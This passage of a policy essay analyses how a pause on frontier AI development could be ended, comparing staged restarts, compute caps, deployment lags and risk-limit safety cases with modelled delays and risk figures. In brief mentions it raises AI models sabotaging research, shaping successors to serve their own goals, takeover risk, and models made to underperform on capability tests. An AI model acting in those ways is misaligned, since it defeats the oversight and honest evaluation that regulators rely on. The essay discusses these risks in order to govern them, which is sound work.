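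The pause ended in December 2017. From then on, a panel had to review each proposal for work likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen before the US health department would fund it. Among other things, the reviewers had to agree that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would answer the same question. By early 2019 the department had approved two influenza projects, both from laboratories whose earlier experiments had helped cause the controversy.

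There was no visible rush, but it is hard to say whether the field caught up because nobody keeps an index of its progress. It is also unclear how much of the calm was due to the review. Half of the stopped work had already resumed, the field was small, and laboratories had not spent the three years without funding accumulating anything that would let them run experiments ten times faster. The case shows that a government can end a pause without returning to the old rules, but it doesn't test whether case-by-case review could hold back developers with several times as many chips as before and billions of dollars at stake.

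### Where AI differs

In most of these cases, no input kept growing unused during the stop, as chips could during an AI halt. Both nuclear powers went on making bombs during the moratorium, but a larger stockpile didn't help anyone design a better bomb. The land speed record and perhaps the US Navy come closest to having such an input, because engineers kept improving jet engines and aircraft for other reasons. These two cases also look most like catch-up, although land speed racing is a hobby and the Navy's case involved a world war.

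Heninger's low count is therefore a poor guide to the odds for AI, which depend much more on whether chips keep accumulating. Record-breaking cars made up almost none of the demand for jet engines, so a pause in record attempts had no effect on engine development. AI companies, however, buy so many chips that a long halt could slow chip production. If production continued anyway, developers would probably use the extra chips far sooner than racing teams used jet engines, because AI companies would already own many of them. The first record by a jet car came five years after jet engines first became easy to buy.

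AI can also speed up its own research, unlike bombs, ships or viruses, so a lead of a few months at the restart might grow. The Soviet Union's head start when nuclear testing resumed in 1961 did not grow. Two years later, the CIA judged the Soviet Union and the United States about equal in most large weapons.

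## Proposals for restarting in stages or behind safety tests

Governments could end a halt gradually. In a *staged restart*, the permitted amount of training or research compute rises in steps. A *gated restart* also requires developers to pass a test or win approval before each step. Gan shows that a staged restart can preserve the full delay from a halt, even when the lab has several times as many chips as before. But the calculation covers only chips, and the regulator has to set the limit correctly.

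### Repeating the old path a year late

In Gan's model, the speed of research at a given capability level depends only on how much compute the lab uses for research. If the lab uses as much research compute at each level after a halt as it would have without one, it takes exactly as long to climb from one level to the next as it would have without the halt.

Because the lab now has more chips, this takes a smaller share of them. Suppose it stops for τ months at the start of the takeoff period. Its compute grows at rate G, so u months after the restart it has e^(Gτ) times as much as it would have had u months into an uninterrupted climb. If it divides its usual research share x₀ by the same factor, the two changes cancel:

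x₀e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

Gan calls this the replay identity. In the scenario, the lab's total compute, K, quadruples during a 12-month halt, so the lab cuts its research share from one half to one eighth. It restarts with the same amount of research compute as when it stopped and adds more at the old rate. The climb takes 18 months, as it would have without the halt, and every milestone arrives exactly 12 months late.

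If the lab goes back to using half its compute for research, the catch-up formula gives a final delay of only 5.2 months. Gan's equations also give results for other shares:

| Research share after the restart | Time from restart to last milestone | Final delay | Time in the upper half of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half (no restriction) | 11.2 months | 5.2 months | 2.1 months |
| One quarter | 14.4 months | 8.4 months | 2.5 months |
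| One eighth | 18 months | 12 months | 2.9 months |
| One twentieth | 23.5 months | 17.5 months | 3.4 months |

If research resumes along its old path, the full 12-month delay remains, but the lab spends all of it at the capability level where it stopped. The lab still crosses the upper half of the index, where most of the danger lies, in 2.9 months. To slow that stretch, a regulator would have to hold research below its old path or halt the lab again later.

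The permitted share also shrinks quickly as halts get longer, to about 3 percent after 24 months and less than 1 percent after 36. The owners of the other chips would have good reason to press for more.

A regulator would also have to allow for better methods. If research is 25 percent more productive after a 12-month halt, the share has to fall to 8 percent. With a share of one eighth, the final delay would be 9.6 months instead of 12.

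Leaks are harder to correct for, because no restart rule can delay capability levels that someone has already reached. In the earlier example, a covert team did a quarter of the missing research during a 12-month halt. If the lab takes over that team's results and from there follows the path it would have taken without the halt, using a fifth of its compute, every higher level arrives 8.1 months late. That is about twice the 4.1-month delay under an unrestricted restart.

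### What customers lose and how much danger remains

Gan's learn-then-replay policy combines the replay with a halt in which the lab puts all its compute into safety research. The versions below differ in how long the halt lasts and how the lab divides its compute afterwards. The cheapest version just meets a limit of about 1.6 percent a month on the risk of catastrophe from each of three companies. At full speed, the total risk of catastrophe over the takeoff period is 75 percent.

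| Version | Length of halt | Research, safety and customer shares after the restart | Loss of five-year service value | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spare compute goes to safety | 12 months | 12.5, 87.5 and 0 percent | 13 percent | 2 percent |
| Safety keeps its usual share | 12 months | 12.5, 5 and 82.5 percent | 4.7 percent | 9 percent |
| Cheapest that meets the risk limit | 7.5 months | 21, 40 and 39 percent | 4.1 percent | 8 percent |

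The five-year losses look small because AI services are far more valuable after the takeoff period, when customers get them in full. Over two years, customers lose everything in the first version and about half in the other two. Gan also assumes that the lab's compute keeps growing throughout, but a company that served no customers for a year would struggle to pay for that growth.

The risk figures are even less certain, because they assume that safety research is as productive as Gan inferred from the AI Futures Project's judgments. If it is only 69 percent as productive, the first version leaves a risk of 8 percent instead of 2. The policy also depends on early lessons applying to later models. If half of that knowledge loses its value as capability rises, even the first version fails to meet the risk limit at the assumed productivity.

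### A cap that rises

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for a slowly rising cap rather than a short pause. It argues that preparation will probably achieve most in a "critical window" just before AI becomes dangerous. A six-month pause that ends before this window doesn't lengthen it, and may shorten it if chips and methods accumulated during the pause speed up progress afterwards. A slowly rising cap that lasts through the window does lengthen it. Nobody would know exactly when the window had begun, so the regulator should be able to tighten or loosen the cap as evidence arrives.

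The essay proposes capping a company's total research compute, with a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap. A separate limit on single training runs would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one run. That limit would be much weaker on its own, since final runs use only about a tenth of research compute.

A rising cap also releases some of the overhang gradually. That makes it easier to enforce than a pause of the same length, because the reward for breaking it grows more slowly. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a cap that rose at half the old rate would make each gain in the length of tasks that AI can do take twice as long. However, the model assumes that better software alone can't cause runaway AI progress.

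A cap can also rise too fast. Suppose a regulator ends a 12-month halt by capping a lab's research compute at the level the lab was using when it stopped, and then raises the cap over time. In the first row of the table, the cap follows the old path. The other schedules start at the same level, so they look just as cautious on the first day.

| Cap on research compute doubles every | Cap stops limiting the lab | Final delay | Time in the upper half of the index |
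|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Never | 12 months | 2.9 months |
| 4 months | Not before the last milestone | 9.2 months | 2.2 months |
| 3 months | 12 months after the restart | 7.4 months | 1.9 months |
| 2 months | 6 months after the restart | 6.2 months | 2.0 months |
| No cap | Immediately | 5.2 months | 2.1 months |

A cap that doubles every three months gives back 4.6 of the 12 months. It also makes the most dangerous stretch slightly shorter than with no cap, because the lab reaches the upper half of the index later than an unrestricted lab would. By then it has more chips, and the cap barely limits it.

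The timing of the steps also matters. Suppose frontier runs were growing fivefold a year before a two-year halt, and the regulator then allows one fivefold step a year. If developers take the first step on the day the halt ends, they train a run two years after the halt began that they would otherwise have trained after one, so the halt delays runs of that size by only one year. Making developers wait 12 months before the first step would keep the delay at two years.

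Developers can also improve their methods during a halt and use them when training restarts. If methods improve threefold a year throughout a two-year halt, a run of the old record size will have nine times the effective compute it would have had before the halt. Effective compute had been growing 15-fold a year (fivefold from compute and threefold from methods), so the ninefold gain equals about ten months of progress at the earlier rate. To preserve the full two-year delay, the regulator would have to limit the first run to a ninth of the old record size. Companies would find it hard to accept a restart so far below where they had stopped.

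The same problem returns on a smaller scale before every step, because developers know when the next increase is due and can prepare data and methods for it. The AI Futures Project worries that a company could get some of this data through its customers. An outside firm could pay to use the company's model, generate training data with it and sell the data back. The group therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on records of customer use. Small, frequent increases would also help, since developers could build up less data and fewer new methods between them.

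### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

A regulator could instead require companies to reserve part of their compute for uses other than capability research. The AI Futures Project suggests a minimum of 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work. If they used the safety compute to improve capability, their rivals would benefit too, so auditors wouldn't have to judge which research was really about safety.

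Companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it to 25 percent once the publication rules worked.

Limiting use to a fixed share of the chip stock works poorly when chips have built up during a halt, because the same share then allows more chips. In Gan's scenario, repeating the old path of progress would take 12.5 percent of the stock after a one-year halt, but only 3 percent after a two-year halt. With a 5 percent limit, progress would therefore be slower than before the halt in the first case and faster in the second.

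The AI Futures Project's own objection to fixed shares is that they gain most of their time at low capability levels, while the group thinks, like Stein-Perlman and Bostrom, that time is worth more later. Gan's equations support the first point. If a lab that has not halted keeps its research share at 7.7 percent, it reaches the last milestone 12 months late, but about 11 of those months come in the lower half of the index. The upper half takes about four months instead of three.

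The share of compute used for capability research is open to dispute, because somebody has to decide which work counts. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish audited totals. It roughly estimates that capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

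On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) say that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that was supposed to use one eighth (12.5 percent) for research could be using 18.5 percent. After a 12-month halt, the final delay would be about 10 months instead of 12.

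Safety research may also reduce danger without any delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that moving compute from customers to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in the paper's scenario, without changing any capability date. Under the paper's limit on how much customers may lose, the best tested rule that also slows capability research lowers that chance by less than one additional percentage point.

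### Lags and waiting periods

A regulator could limit which models companies may use for research instead of limiting chips. Under the AI Futures Project's version, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. This rule slows progress most when each new model is much better at research than the last, so most of the slowdown comes at high capability levels. It also delays the point when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own goals. The public would get new models before companies could use them to speed up their own research.

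However, a lag does little about a build-up of chips. On the day a year-long halt ends, every model from before the halt is already more than nine months old, so companies could immediately use the best of them on all the chips they had accumulated. The lag would matter only once the first new models arrived.

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposes a similar but shorter delay. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. The aim is to prevent AI systems from designing generation after generation of successors without humans following what they do.

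Two groups have estimated how much time such waits would gain if companies kept them up:

| Source | Waiting period | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 60–90 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| Lifland | 60–90 days | AI automates nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |
| Lifland | 14 days | AI automates nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
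| Gould and Bostock | 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Gould and Bostock | 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days |

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls a waiting period of 60 to 90 days a good first step but too short. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the delay is so short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Their agreement with Lifland is weak evidence, because both sources use the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff.

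Lifland also applies that model to Anthropic's decision to postpone pre-training by six weeks. It estimates that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The new AI model may be about a month late, but research continues, and the later milestones depend mostly on research. A restart rule that covered only large training runs would have the same weakness, because research could continue.

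Whether a waiting period creates an overhang of its own depends on how it is designed. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a wait of 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90. The company would give an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model, then use that version only for safety tests until the wait ended. It could keep training the model in the meantime. Blocking further training too would let unused methods pile up and would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing.

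elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally use both kinds of rule, because a compute cap slows progress at once while a lag does more in the long term. That combination would suit the end of a halt. The cap would hold back the stored chips from the first day, and the lag would take effect as new models appeared.

### Safety cases with a monthly risk limit

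In August 2026, the AI Futures Project thought the ideal rule would limit risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company's plans for the coming period. The government would average their estimates and require each company to stay below a limit, such as a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month. The group guessed that this rule could cut the chance of AI taking over from 75 percent to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

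It argues for a risk limit on the grounds that speed is only a rough measure of danger. If a company caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, withdrawing the model until the company had fixed the problem would help more than slowing down. A risk limit would reward withdrawing the model, as well as using slower but safer methods, such as keeping a model's reasoning readable. It would also let companies move faster when they could show that doing so was safe.

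In principle, this approach should also work best for dealing with an overhang, because assessors would judge the actual run a company proposed, including any chips, data and methods it had saved up. A company that wanted to use four times its old compute on the first day would have to show that it could control the resulting model.

Keeping to a risk limit causes a delay of unpredictable length. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would start at about 57 times the risk limit. Even with all compute going to safety research at the assumed productivity, closing that gap takes at least 17.2 months. A lab that slows down just enough to stay within the limit finishes the takeoff period with a delay of 12 months. If safety research is half as productive, the delay grows to 25 months, and at a quarter it grows to 52. A government whose rival could catch up in a year would probably relax the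 limit long before then.

The AI Futures Project lists several other problems. Assessors would need good judgment in a field where existing outside reviews don't give numerical risk estimates. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe. A government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a compute cap that applies equally to everyone. The limit would reward low risk in the near term, but might do little for research whose benefits come years later.

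Under that pressure, the tests could become a formality. OpenAI judged its own restart in 2026. The American review of risky virus research used a separate panel, but it covered only a handful of projects involving much less money. If assessors approve every step on schedule, a gated restart is the same as a staged one, and how much of the delay remains depends only on the schedule.

By December the group had changed its preference. Lifland now favours compute caps and links to one of the group's posts, whose title calls pacing by safety cases the wrong approach "right now". Lifland still wants the government to be able to block dangerous training, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. But Lifland expects such decisions to depend on disputed judgments, given the current state of risk assessment.

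Gan's comparison of the rules is another reason to be cautious about delays that come late. Under all ten sets of assumptions Gan tries about how safety research works, minimum compute shares reduce the chance of catastrophe, by 15 to 71 points. The risk limit's effect ranges from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase, and the effect of a lag on research models ranges from a 36-point reduction to a 12-point increase. Models are most dangerous at high capability, so extra months at that stage are valuable only if safety research makes good use of them. If safety research achieves nothing, a lag that causes a year's delay raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 points, while minimum shares raise it by 5.4.

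A regulator could also start with a cap and revise it as evidence comes in. Gan cites Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), who show that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, however people learn about a technology's dangers. This supports adjusting a restart instead of fixing every step beforehand. But their result concerns uncertainty about the danger, so it doesn't settle what to do when the main uncertainty is how much safety research helps, as in Gan's model.

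### What the law could require

The waiting period is one principle in Amodei's outline for US law. The others are risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside companies, and measures to pace frontier development more generally. According to the passages Lifland quotes, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block training, internal use or public release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Every new frontier run after a halt would therefore need an assessment before it began.

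Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that following it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, comes closest to providing a legal basis for a staged restart. Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the draft would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Such a limit would cover saved methods and data as well as chips, so it would avoid the main weakness of a compute cap. But it would need reliable measurements of capabilities, including those of unreleased models. The AI Futures Project expects companies to be tempted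 to make their models underperform in tests, though it thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, longer than many of the halts under discussion.

### Rivals outside the scheme

A slow restart preserves the delay gained from the halt only if everyone near the frontier follows it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* notes that caps on individual companies hold back only the leaders, so others catch up. Companies might also split into several smaller ones, each with its own allowance.

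How a slowdown affects competition between countries depends largely on who has the chips. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If American companies cut the share of their compute used for research to one eighth while China used half, then for every 100 units of compute in China, American companies would have about 112 units for research and China would have 50.

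However, Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If three American companies split the American total equally, each would have about 37 units for research, less than a single Chinese project with 50. Under a strict cap, the American lead in chips would then protect the country only if the companies could work together or the government could lift the cap quickly.

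Lifting the cap quickly would bring back the problem the staged restart was meant to solve. Suppose that, in Gan's scenario, a lab has replayed its old path for a year after a 12-month halt, and its government then becomes alarmed and removes the limit. Research compute immediately quadruples. The lab covers the remaining 71 percent of the index in 3.3 months instead of six, and reaches the last milestone 9.3 months late instead of 12. The delay shrinks by a modest amount, under three months, but all of that time is lost from the most dangerous period of capability growth.

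### Too slow or not slow enough

Some critics expect stagnation after a halt, with no jump in capability for a staged restart to control. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI's rapid progress depends on rising investment, which depends on momentum, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", after which only the slow improvement of chips would drive progress. For wolajacy, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. A winter seems unlikely after a short halt, given the demand for existing models, but a long halt followed by years of strict caps could cause one.

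Katja Grace argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that AI is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about the technology if it is so valuable. Grace thinks the harm from regulating too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating too little. On that view, a regulator who is unsure how fast a cap should rise should choose the slower schedule.

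Lifland also wants to go beyond controlled growth, by pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to seek an international agreement, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

Irving (2026) suggests in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a single company could begin with a conditional pause. The company would stop capability research, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume training if its example did not persuade others to stop. The restart would depend on what rivals did as well as on the state of safety research. Irving warns that companies would find such a promise hard to keep, because the evidence about whether others were responding would be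 ambiguous and companies don't usually act on ambiguous evidence.
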